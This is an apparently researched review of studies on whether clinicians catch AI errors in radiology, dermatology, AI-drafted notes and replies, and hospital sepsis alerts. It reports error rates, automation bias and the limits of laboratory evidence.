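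*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) did include a round without AI. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. In the last three rounds, a sham AI labelled each X-ray "Normal" or "Abnormal" and was wrong on 12 of them. The researchers dropped one radiologist from the analysis for not fully believing the cover story.

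The sham AI labeled four of the cancers normal. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the output. The sham AI also labeled eight healthy patients abnormal. The radiologists ordered unnecessary scans for 51.4% of these patients without AI and for 80.5% to 86.0% with it. The figures for missed cancers are very uncertain, because five radiologists each read only four such cases, for a total of 20 readings per round.

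Bernstein and colleagues also cite a 2004 experiment with an older generation of mammogram software. When the software failed to mark a cancer, 21% of readers using it found the cancer, compared with 46% of a separate group reading without it. The software has changed completely since then, but the 25-percentage-point loss in sensitivity is not far from the 32-point loss in the 2026 study.

### Does experience protect?

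In Dratsch's experiment, experience offered some protection. When the suggested grade was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct grades as the inexperienced ones. They also moved much less towards suggested grades that were too high. But the missing marks still misled the ten readers in the 2026 study, who had a median of 14 years' experience.

The largest of these radiology studies, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), found that experience did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI. It analysed readings of 324 chest X-ray cases by 140 radiologists. For each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lung, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how far that probability was from the reference answer, with and without AI.

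The effect of AI differed widely between radiologists. When they judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, AI brought one radiologist's estimates 5.6 points closer to the reference answer and moved another's 8.9 points further away. Across all 15 findings, after correction for chance variation, the half of the radiologists who benefited least did slightly worse with AI than without it. Radiologists' years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging, previous use of AI and accuracy when reading alone did not predict who would benefit.

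Many other studies have reported that the weakest readers gain most from AI. Yu and colleagues show how such a result can be a statistical artifact. A radiologist who does badly on some cases by chance when reading without AI will probably do better on them next time, with or without it. The researchers found a strong link between low skill and large gains when they measured both on the same cases, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for each.

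The two results on experience are compatible because Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of advice that was usually close to correct. An experienced radiologist who relies on her own judgment may resist more of the AI's errors but also ignore more of its good advice, and these two effects could cancel out. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior staff are a reliable check on the AI. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to the AI before deciding who should use it.

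### Faulty advice on skin lesions

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, asked 302 people, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to sort magnified images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis.

In a further experiment with 155 participants, the researchers altered some of the output so that it favoured a random wrong diagnosis. Normal output had improved participants' accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points, but faulty output lowered it by 6.3. Every experience group lost accuracy, including people who had been reading such images for more than ten years, although that group had only 14 members. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that people who trust the AI enough to benefit from it are also vulnerable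 when it fails.

Confidence partly protected experts from being swayed by the AI. In the first experiment, the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly someone reached a diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with them, experts changed their diagnosis 53.9% of the time if they were unsure and 29.8% of the time if they were confident. Confident experts were usually right and gained nothing from the AI on average, so the researchers suggest that they ignore it or not use it. The least experienced participants tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis even when they were confident.

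In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) found far less harm from wrong advice. In an online experiment, they showed photographs of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians. Participants typed up to three possible diagnoses, then saw the AI's suggestion and could add it to their list, put it first or ignore it. The standard version of the AI was right only 47% of the time, but it raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary care physicians.

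When the AI was wrong, participants replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. That figure is low partly because in most cases they had no correct diagnosis to give up. If their accuracy on these images was close to their average, a figure of 2% would mean that dermatologists gave up about 7% of their correct diagnoses and primary care physicians about 15%. Those rates are still well below what Dratsch's results would suggest. The researchers had told participants that the AI was imperfect and gave them the correct answer after every image, so they could see how often it failed. Doctors who use such tools at work seldom get feedback so quickly.

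The experiment also revealed a fairness problem that testing the AI alone would have missed. Without AI, participants were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The AI was about equally accurate on both, yet its suggestions widened the gap among primary care physicians by five percentage points. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary care physicians may not know which of the AI's suggestions they can rule out on dark skin.

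### Newer experiments and neglected advice

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable recent result. The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians 12 skin images each, with AI that was wrong on two or three of them. They also asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Wrong advice lowered the lay people's accuracy by 15 to 21 percentage points, depending on the explanation that came with it. The physicians benefited whether or not the AI was right, although those who saw its answer before giving their own did worse when it was wrong. In contrast to Groh's result, AI assistance also reduced differences in accuracy between skin tones.

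MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians "were not tripped up" by incorrect AI. But without help, the physicians' leading diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. That left few correct diagnoses for the AI to change, so the experiment is a weak test of whether physicians would keep a correct diagnosis when the AI is wrong.

Two other studies measured this directly by counting only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes a professional dermatology task in which participants kept their own correct answer 85% of the time when the AI was wrong. But they accepted correct advice only 10% of the time when they had been wrong themselves. Misleading advice still lowered their accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9%.

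Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a more even balance between accepting correct advice and resisting wrong advice. They studied 46 physicians in dermatology who answered written questions with help from a language model. The physicians accepted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of those where they had been right. Their overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

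A rise in average accuracy may therefore be weak evidence that clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports that PanDerm, an AI model for skin images, raised the accuracy of 41 clinicians from 69% to 80%. The model alone scored 81%, so the clinicians did no measurably better than if they had accepted all its answers. They must have corrected some of its errors and introduced others.

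Dermatologists also make more mistakes on the skin images that AI misclassifies, according to *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026). The exceptions are the best argument for clinician review. In Xu's experiments, AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but people did better on images with atypical features or irrelevant objects, as HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports. An expert who recognizes that a ruler or pen mark caused the software's error can correct it.

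### Are missed warnings worse than false alarms?

The two experiments that tested radiologists with and without AI agree about missed warnings and disagree about false alarms.

| | Cancers missed when the AI gave no warning | Healthy patients sent for more tests after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | 29% alone, 61% with AI | 79% alone, 61% with AI |
| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays | 2.7% alone, 20.7–33.0% with AI | 51.4% alone, 80.5–86.0% with AI |

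Some of the disagreement may come from how the software presented its output. Bernstein's sham AI called the whole X-ray "Abnormal" and gave no degree of suspicion, while the mammogram tool gave each mark a score, which could be low. False alarms also had more influence in two other experiments. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. Yu and colleagues found that AI did more harm when it overestimated the probability of a finding than when it underestimated it by the same amount. They warn against drawing conclusions from this about how radiologists think, because the AI's estimates were correlated with the true probability and the radiologist's own opinion.

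Some radiologists seem to accept both the AI's missed cancers and its false alarms. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist made the final decision after either AI or another radiologist had read the mammogram. Sensitivity was 85.2% after AI and 90.7% after a colleague, and specificity was also lower after AI. The AI and the first radiologists had found almost the same share of cancers, so the radiologists making the final decision seem to have been better at catching cancers a colleague had missed than those the AI had missed.

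A missed warning is usually worse for the individual patient, because nobody orders the test that would find the cancer, but false alarms affect many more people. In the invented screening example earlier, the tool missed one cancer and wrongly flagged 99 healthy women for every 1,000 screened. If clinicians recalled even a tenth of those 99 because of the flag, about ten women would have unnecessary tests. Clinicians are also likely to be better at catching false alarms than missed warnings, because a flag shows them where to look.

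### What laboratory studies can't show

In all these experiments, clinicians read images that researchers had selected, and no patient's care depended on the answer. These conditions affect the results in several ways, not always in the same direction.

Disease is far more common in the test sets than in practice. Two thirds of the women in the 2026 mammogram study had cancer. The Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe puts the figure at about 0.4% in North American screening. He also says that people miss more targets as targets become rarer (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Laboratory studies therefore probably understate how many cancers readers miss and overstate how many healthy people they recall. They may also understate how reassuring it is when the AI marks nothing in real screening, where almost all unmarked mammograms are normal.

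The AI is also wrong far more often in these studies than a hospital would accept. It failed on 28 of the 60 mammograms in the 2026 study and 12 of the last 40 in Dratsch's. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying Dratsch's figures directly to practice for this reason, and because the AI was simulated. Treating them as the overall effect of AI would greatly overestimate the harm. But they probably underestimate the harm from each error, because readers who notice frequent mistakes become more suspicious. Hall quotes Clauser, who wrote an editorial on the 2026 study, as warning that, conversely, radiologists who are used to good performance might overlook a change after a software update.

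When researchers invent the errors, their choice of errors affects the results. Tschandl and colleagues substituted random diagnoses, some of which an expert could dismiss at a glance, so real errors might mislead experts more often. Bernstein and colleagues put theirs in cases that radiologists usually read correctly, which they believe made the errors easier to resist and reduced their effect. Because the radiologists missed almost none of these cases to begin with, they also had almost no room to improve.

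The lack of real consequences in experiments probably affects the two kinds of error differently. Experiments may exaggerate the harm done when the AI fails to flag a cancer, because a radiologist who could miss a real patient's cancer has a stronger reason to search an unmarked image again. With false alarms, real consequences may make radiologists more likely to agree with the AI. In Bernstein's study, radiologists ordered slightly more unnecessary scans when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file (86.0%) than when they believed it would be deleted (80.5%). The pressure to agree would be greater in a real hospital, where a patient could sue over an alarm that the doctor dismissed.

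Participants also know that someone is watching them, which tends to make people more careful. Bernstein and colleagues told participants that their performance would be compared with that of their peers. Many participants did the readings on days set aside for research or administration, when they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift. Both conditions make participants better at catching the AI's mistakes in a study than they would be at the end of a busy day.

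However, experiments often withhold information that would help a clinician catch a mistake. Bernstein's radiologists saw only a frontal X-ray, with no medical history and no side view. The doctors in Groh's study had one photograph and couldn't ask how long the rash had been there or look at the rest of the skin. With so little information, they had less reason to overrule the AI than they might have had with the patient in the room.

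## Do doctors catch mistakes in what language models write?

A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist which spot to check, but nothing in an AI-written note points the doctor to possible errors. If one sentence in forty is wrong, she has to compare all forty with a conversation she only partly remembers.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations. During one telephone call, the clinician said that an examination would normally come next but wasn't possible. The scribe still wrote a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. A colleague reading the note later would assume that someone had seen the rash.

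Omissions are even harder to detect than inventions like this one, according to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which looked at AI summaries of patients' records.

Checking drafts also takes time. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note, according to the review *For the record*. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own. In those cases, the drafts would save time only if physicians checked them less.

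### Planted errors in diagnostic advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of whether training protects doctors from wrong advice. The trial ran in Pakistan from June 20 to August 15, 2025, and NEJM AI later published it. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases.

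Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

| | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

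These averages probably understate the effect of each error. If they cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may be even larger.

But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from help the second group didn't get rather than harm from the errors. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, though evidently not enough.

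Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer each dermatology question before and after seeing a language model's answer. They could therefore distinguish cases where the model led physicians into a mistake from cases where it failed to correct one. The model, Llama-4 Scout, searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cited what it found. After seeing its answers, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

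Most of the harm occurred when physicians thought a citation supported the model's wrong answer. When the model was wrong and the physicians had been right, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported the model, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw no support. The researchers didn't assign citations at random, so a persuasive wrong answer may have led physicians both to see support and to change their minds. Still, a doctor who checks the cited source, as a careful reviewer should, can come away more convinced of a mistake.

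### Replies to patients

Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor then edits and sends. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor received 18 simulated patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

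According to Epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct each error, so in at least a fifth of cases a doctor edited the draft but left the error in place. An edit is therefore poor evidence that the doctor has checked the facts.

In 2024, researchers at Mass General Brigham judged 7% of AI-drafted replies unsafe if left unedited. If doctors missed two thirds of those, nearly 5% of the replies they sent would be unsafe. This figure is only an illustration, because it combines two studies with different drafts and doctors. Doctors writing without AI can also make dangerous mistakes, and Biro's experiment had no comparison group that wrote its own replies.

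Doctors also seem warier of drafts in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In hospital pilots, few doctors used the drafts, which almost always needed editing, and the measured time savings were inconsistent. Doctors who ignore the drafts avoid their errors, but the hospital gains little from the software.

### Notes that doctors sign

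In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis tried an AI scribe for two months and assessed 356 of its drafts (Taylor, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They found that 18% of the drafts had omissions, 11.5% had invented content, and 5.3% had errors that could do serious harm if uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan.

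The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians had changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Neither figure shows how many errors they missed. The physicians had no concerns about two thirds of the drafts they assessed, so many of the untouched notes may have been fine. But they could report only the errors they noticed, so there may have been more. They also differed widely in how much they edited, with one physician changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

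Doctors do make substantial corrections. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits to AI-drafted notes at the University of California, Irvine. Tests, procedures and orders were involved in 40.0% of the edits and medication in 27.3%, while only 7.2% concerned language style. In one example, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician corrected it to 500 mg. A doctor would hardly miss that error, but an incorrect dose of 250 mg would have looked normal. The researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so they couldn't count the errors that clinicians missed.

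*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners. Of the 141 who used AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, but 16% said they corrected a tenth or less.

Better evidence that review works comes from speech recognition, which turns a doctor's words into text. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced this way from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often turns its sentence into nonsense, which helps the reader notice it, while a sentence containing a language model's mistake usually still makes sense.

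The audit by Fox and colleagues indicates how often notes contain errors for doctors to catch. They ran 142 consultations, some recorded with actors and some written for the study, through the three scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models flagged possible errors in the notes, and two models then tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of notes, at least one error survived this check. Two clinicians reviewed samples of these errors and upheld 32 out of 33.

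The count depends heavily on what the reviewer accepts as an error. When Fox and colleagues re-examined a sample with the same model and evidence, the model confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. The scribes also lacked the patient records that many hospitals would give them. The share of faulty notes falls to 24.8% after excluding the invented identities and dates that a record might have prevented. The lead author works for Composo, which evaluates AI products. No clinician edited these notes, so the audit measures the errors that reach the doctor. Researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the consultations to count the errors that doctors miss.

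### Better decisions with imperfect review

A doctor who misses some of a model's errors may still make better decisions with its help. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials that tested this. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In their 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the two later trials.

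Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4. They asked 101 US generalist physicians to write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician did two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions, and plans earned points for including the right actions and avoiding harmful ones.

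The physicians scored higher with AI, but below the best models alone. When they used GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it and often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model's. The doctors' and the model's plans each included useful steps that the other had missed, which is a reason not to accept or reject a model's answer whole.

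Wu and colleagues also tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools without a doctor. Following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the model had only implied it, so a doctor might have supplied some of these steps without noticing that they were unstated.

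These trials measure the quality of the final decision. They don't show how often doctors rejected advice that was wrong.

### When the model checks the doctor

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, a language model checks the clinicians' work rather than the reverse. Penda's clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor, enter their notes into the patient's record. A tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, which automatically returns comments and issues a red alert if it rates something as wrong or harmful. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one officer says the tool helped her find a baby's heart defect that she would have missed on any other day.

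An early study by Penda and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with an AI support tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, run between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had the tool.

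An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. But the officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified 71.6% of the time.

This arrangement has an advantage over reviewing a draft because the officer records a view of the patient before the model comments. If the model misses an error, the patient gets the care the officer would have given without it, provided officers stay as careful as they were before they had the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on the tool could erode officers' skills.

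### Do rarer errors make review harder?

Wu and colleagues argue that more capable models can increase the risk from automation bias, because their errors are harder to detect. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) makes the same argument about AI scribes, saying that a doctor would stay alert if a scribe were wrong half the time but is tempted to skim when it is right 95% of the time. This is plausible, since people searching images are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. After signing 200 correct notes, a doctor has had no practice at finding mistakes and has learned that looking for them usually turns up nothing.

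Care doesn't necessarily get worse when doctors catch a smaller share of errors, though. Suppose an old model makes a harmful error in 10% of notes and doctors miss half of them, so 5% of signed notes contain one. A new model makes such errors in 1% of notes and doctors miss 90% of them, so 0.9% of signed notes contain one. Patients are safer, but doctors now remove only one error per 1,000 notes, down from 50, and they still have to read every note. The gain would shrink if the remaining errors were more dangerous than the old ones.

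Testing the argument would require giving doctors the same task with different AI error rates, and none of the studies here did that. The AI's error rate did vary between studies. It was by far the lowest in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), but that study tested a model that reads tissue images rather than one that writes text.

| Study | AI | How often it was wrong | What happened |
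|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o with planted errors | 3 of 6 cases | Reasoning scores fell by 14.0 points |
| Biro and colleagues | AI-drafted replies | 4 of 18 drafts | Doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout with citations | About 1 in 8 questions | Physicians gave up 17 of 48 correct answers |
| *Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Pathology image model | 120 of 5,264 readings | Pathologists adopted a harmful error in 12 readings |

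The pathologists' result counts against the idea that reviewers stop noticing errors once errors become rare. But the pathologists could see the tissue, and they may already have been wrong in some of the 120 readings, which would leave fewer correct diagnoses for the AI's errors to overturn. They also knew they were in a trial and hadn't spent months seeing correct output.

Most of the evidence on text comes from models that newer ones outperform. GPT-4o is old, and Llama-4 Scout was weaker than GPT-5 in Chanda's tests. Wu's trial used the most capable model, GPT-5.4, but didn't count how often physicians accepted its mistakes. Researchers could test the effect of rarer errors directly by giving groups of doctors the same drafts but planting errors at different rates, for example in one in five drafts for one group and one in a hundred for another. The trial would have to be large, because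 a doctor in the second group would need to review 1,000 drafts to encounter ten errors.

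## What happened when hospitals put sepsis alerts into use?

Sepsis alerts have run in hundreds of US hospitals since 2018, so researchers can study how clinicians respond to them in routine care. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the US, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Doctors can treat it with antibiotics and fluids, but the early signs, such as a fast pulse or a fever, also occur in many patients who don't have it.

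### From patient record to alert

Epic sells hospitals a medical record system with a built-in sepsis alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. Every 15 minutes, the software calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, using 66 variables from the patient's record. The score isn't a percentage chance of sepsis, and each health system chooses the threshold for an alert.

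The hospital also decides who gets the alert and what they should do next. In the two children's emergency departments studied in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), a pop-up interrupted the nurse, and clinicians then had to call a "sepsis huddle" about the child. The doctor may order a lactate test and a blood culture to look for bacteria, start antibiotics and fluids, or decide that the alert is false. The FDA regulates such alarms as devices because the decision is urgent, even though the software can't treat anyone.

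### An alert that echoed the doctors

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had adequately evaluated it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's score reached the alert threshold in 18% of all stays, but the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

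Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. In 183 of those, the patient had not received antibiotics in time. So about one in 38 stays with an alert involved a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

Epic had reported much better accuracy. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered an imprecise definition (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

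In a later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the score rose before or after doctors suspected sepsis. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They calculated the AUROC three times for 77,582 hospital stays, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

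| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's data reflect clinicians' existing suspicions of sepsis (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024)). An order for a blood culture, for example, suggests that somebody is already worried about infection. Accuracy may also fall partly because the model has less information early in a stay. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations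 had used the same model in different workflows and reported benefits to patients.

If Wiens is right, the alert is poorly suited to clinician review. A doctor who orders a blood culture and then gets an alert may take it as a second opinion, but the alert partly reflects her own order, so it would add very little support for her judgment.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

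The revised score had a higher AUROC than the original at every health system (0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84). Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted. Among the sepsis patients it flagged in time, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, depending on the health system. The revised score therefore does seem to give clinicians information they haven't already acted on.

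Most of the model's alerts are still false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients didn't have sepsis. At the University of Michigan, the researchers also had to leave out the 30% of sepsis cases that began in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't give a reliable score that early.

Even a correct alert may come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* asked 153 clinicians to read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and say when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the formal definition that developers often use to train models. In Tuttle's study, the median alert came two hours before onset. Clinicians may recognise sepsis sooner in a written case than on a busy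 ward, but the formal onset could still be too late a target for a model to predict.

### Why most alerts are false

Tuttle and colleagues ran the revised model silently at three hospitals in the Boston area, so no clinician saw its alerts. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. The model had 62% sensitivity and 87.6% specificity, which means that it flagged 12.4% of patients without sepsis. In 10,000 stays at those rates, 330 patients have sepsis and 9,670 don't:

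Correct flags: 330 × 62% ≈ 205

False flags: 9,670 × 12.4% ≈ 1,199

Share of flags that are correct: 205 ÷ (205 + 1,199) ≈ 15%

About six in every seven flagged patients don't have sepsis. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it 29 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. A much better model, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would still flag 297 patients correctly and 484 falsely, so 38% of its flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct, it would need a specificity of about 97%.

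Sepsis is so dangerous that examining seven patients to find one who has it could well be worth the effort. But the software recalculates the score throughout the stay, so staff may get several alerts about the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed each prediction separately, instead of once per stay, they counted 24 false alerts for every true one.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours to reduce interruptions for staff. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours and found that the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come at the right time. Muting may therefore remove some of the alerts that clinicians most need.

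### TREWS and the clinicians who answered it

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Bayesian Health now sells. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital where clinicians' feedback led the developers to make TREWS wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting. A clinician can open the alert, see the software's analysis and record whether the patient has sepsis.

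Across five hospitals, TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians recorded a judgment on 89% of the alerts, and on 73% within three hours, which is a high response rate for hospital alerts. They agreed that the patient had sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged.

In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported on 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had in-hospital mortality 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment, a relative reduction of 18.7%, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The company says patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on its alerts in time, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

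This comparison wasn't randomised, so it doesn't establish that the quick response saved them, although that wording suggests it did. All these patients had an alert, and whether a clinician confirmed it promptly depended on the patient, the clinician and the shift. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which might leave an alert unanswered for hours and also give worse care in other ways. Clinicians at these hospitals were also more likely to dismiss a correct alert when the patient lacked the typical symptoms of sepsis, and such patients may be harder to treat regardless of how anyone responds to the alert.

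Adams and colleagues adjusted for patients' symptoms and severity, but they couldn't adjust for everything a doctor notices at the bedside. The study also had no group of patients without TREWS, so it can't show how many lives the alert itself saved. It is better evidence that an alert is of little use unless somebody responds.

The Cleveland Clinic had installed the software at 13 hospitals by September 2025 (Cleveland Clinic, 2025). The FDA gave it 510(k) clearance on April 30, 2026, finding it substantially equivalent to an existing device (FDA, 2026).

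### Did other alerts save lives?

The largest randomised trial tested an alert simple enough for a nurse to check by hand. SCREEN, by Arabi and colleagues, covered 45 wards and about 60,000 adults at five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. The wards switched on the alert at different times, in random order. The alert used a standard three-item score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and went to the patient's nurse and doctor if at least two items were abnormal. Staff were trained in how to respond and were expected to acknowledge and document each alert, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

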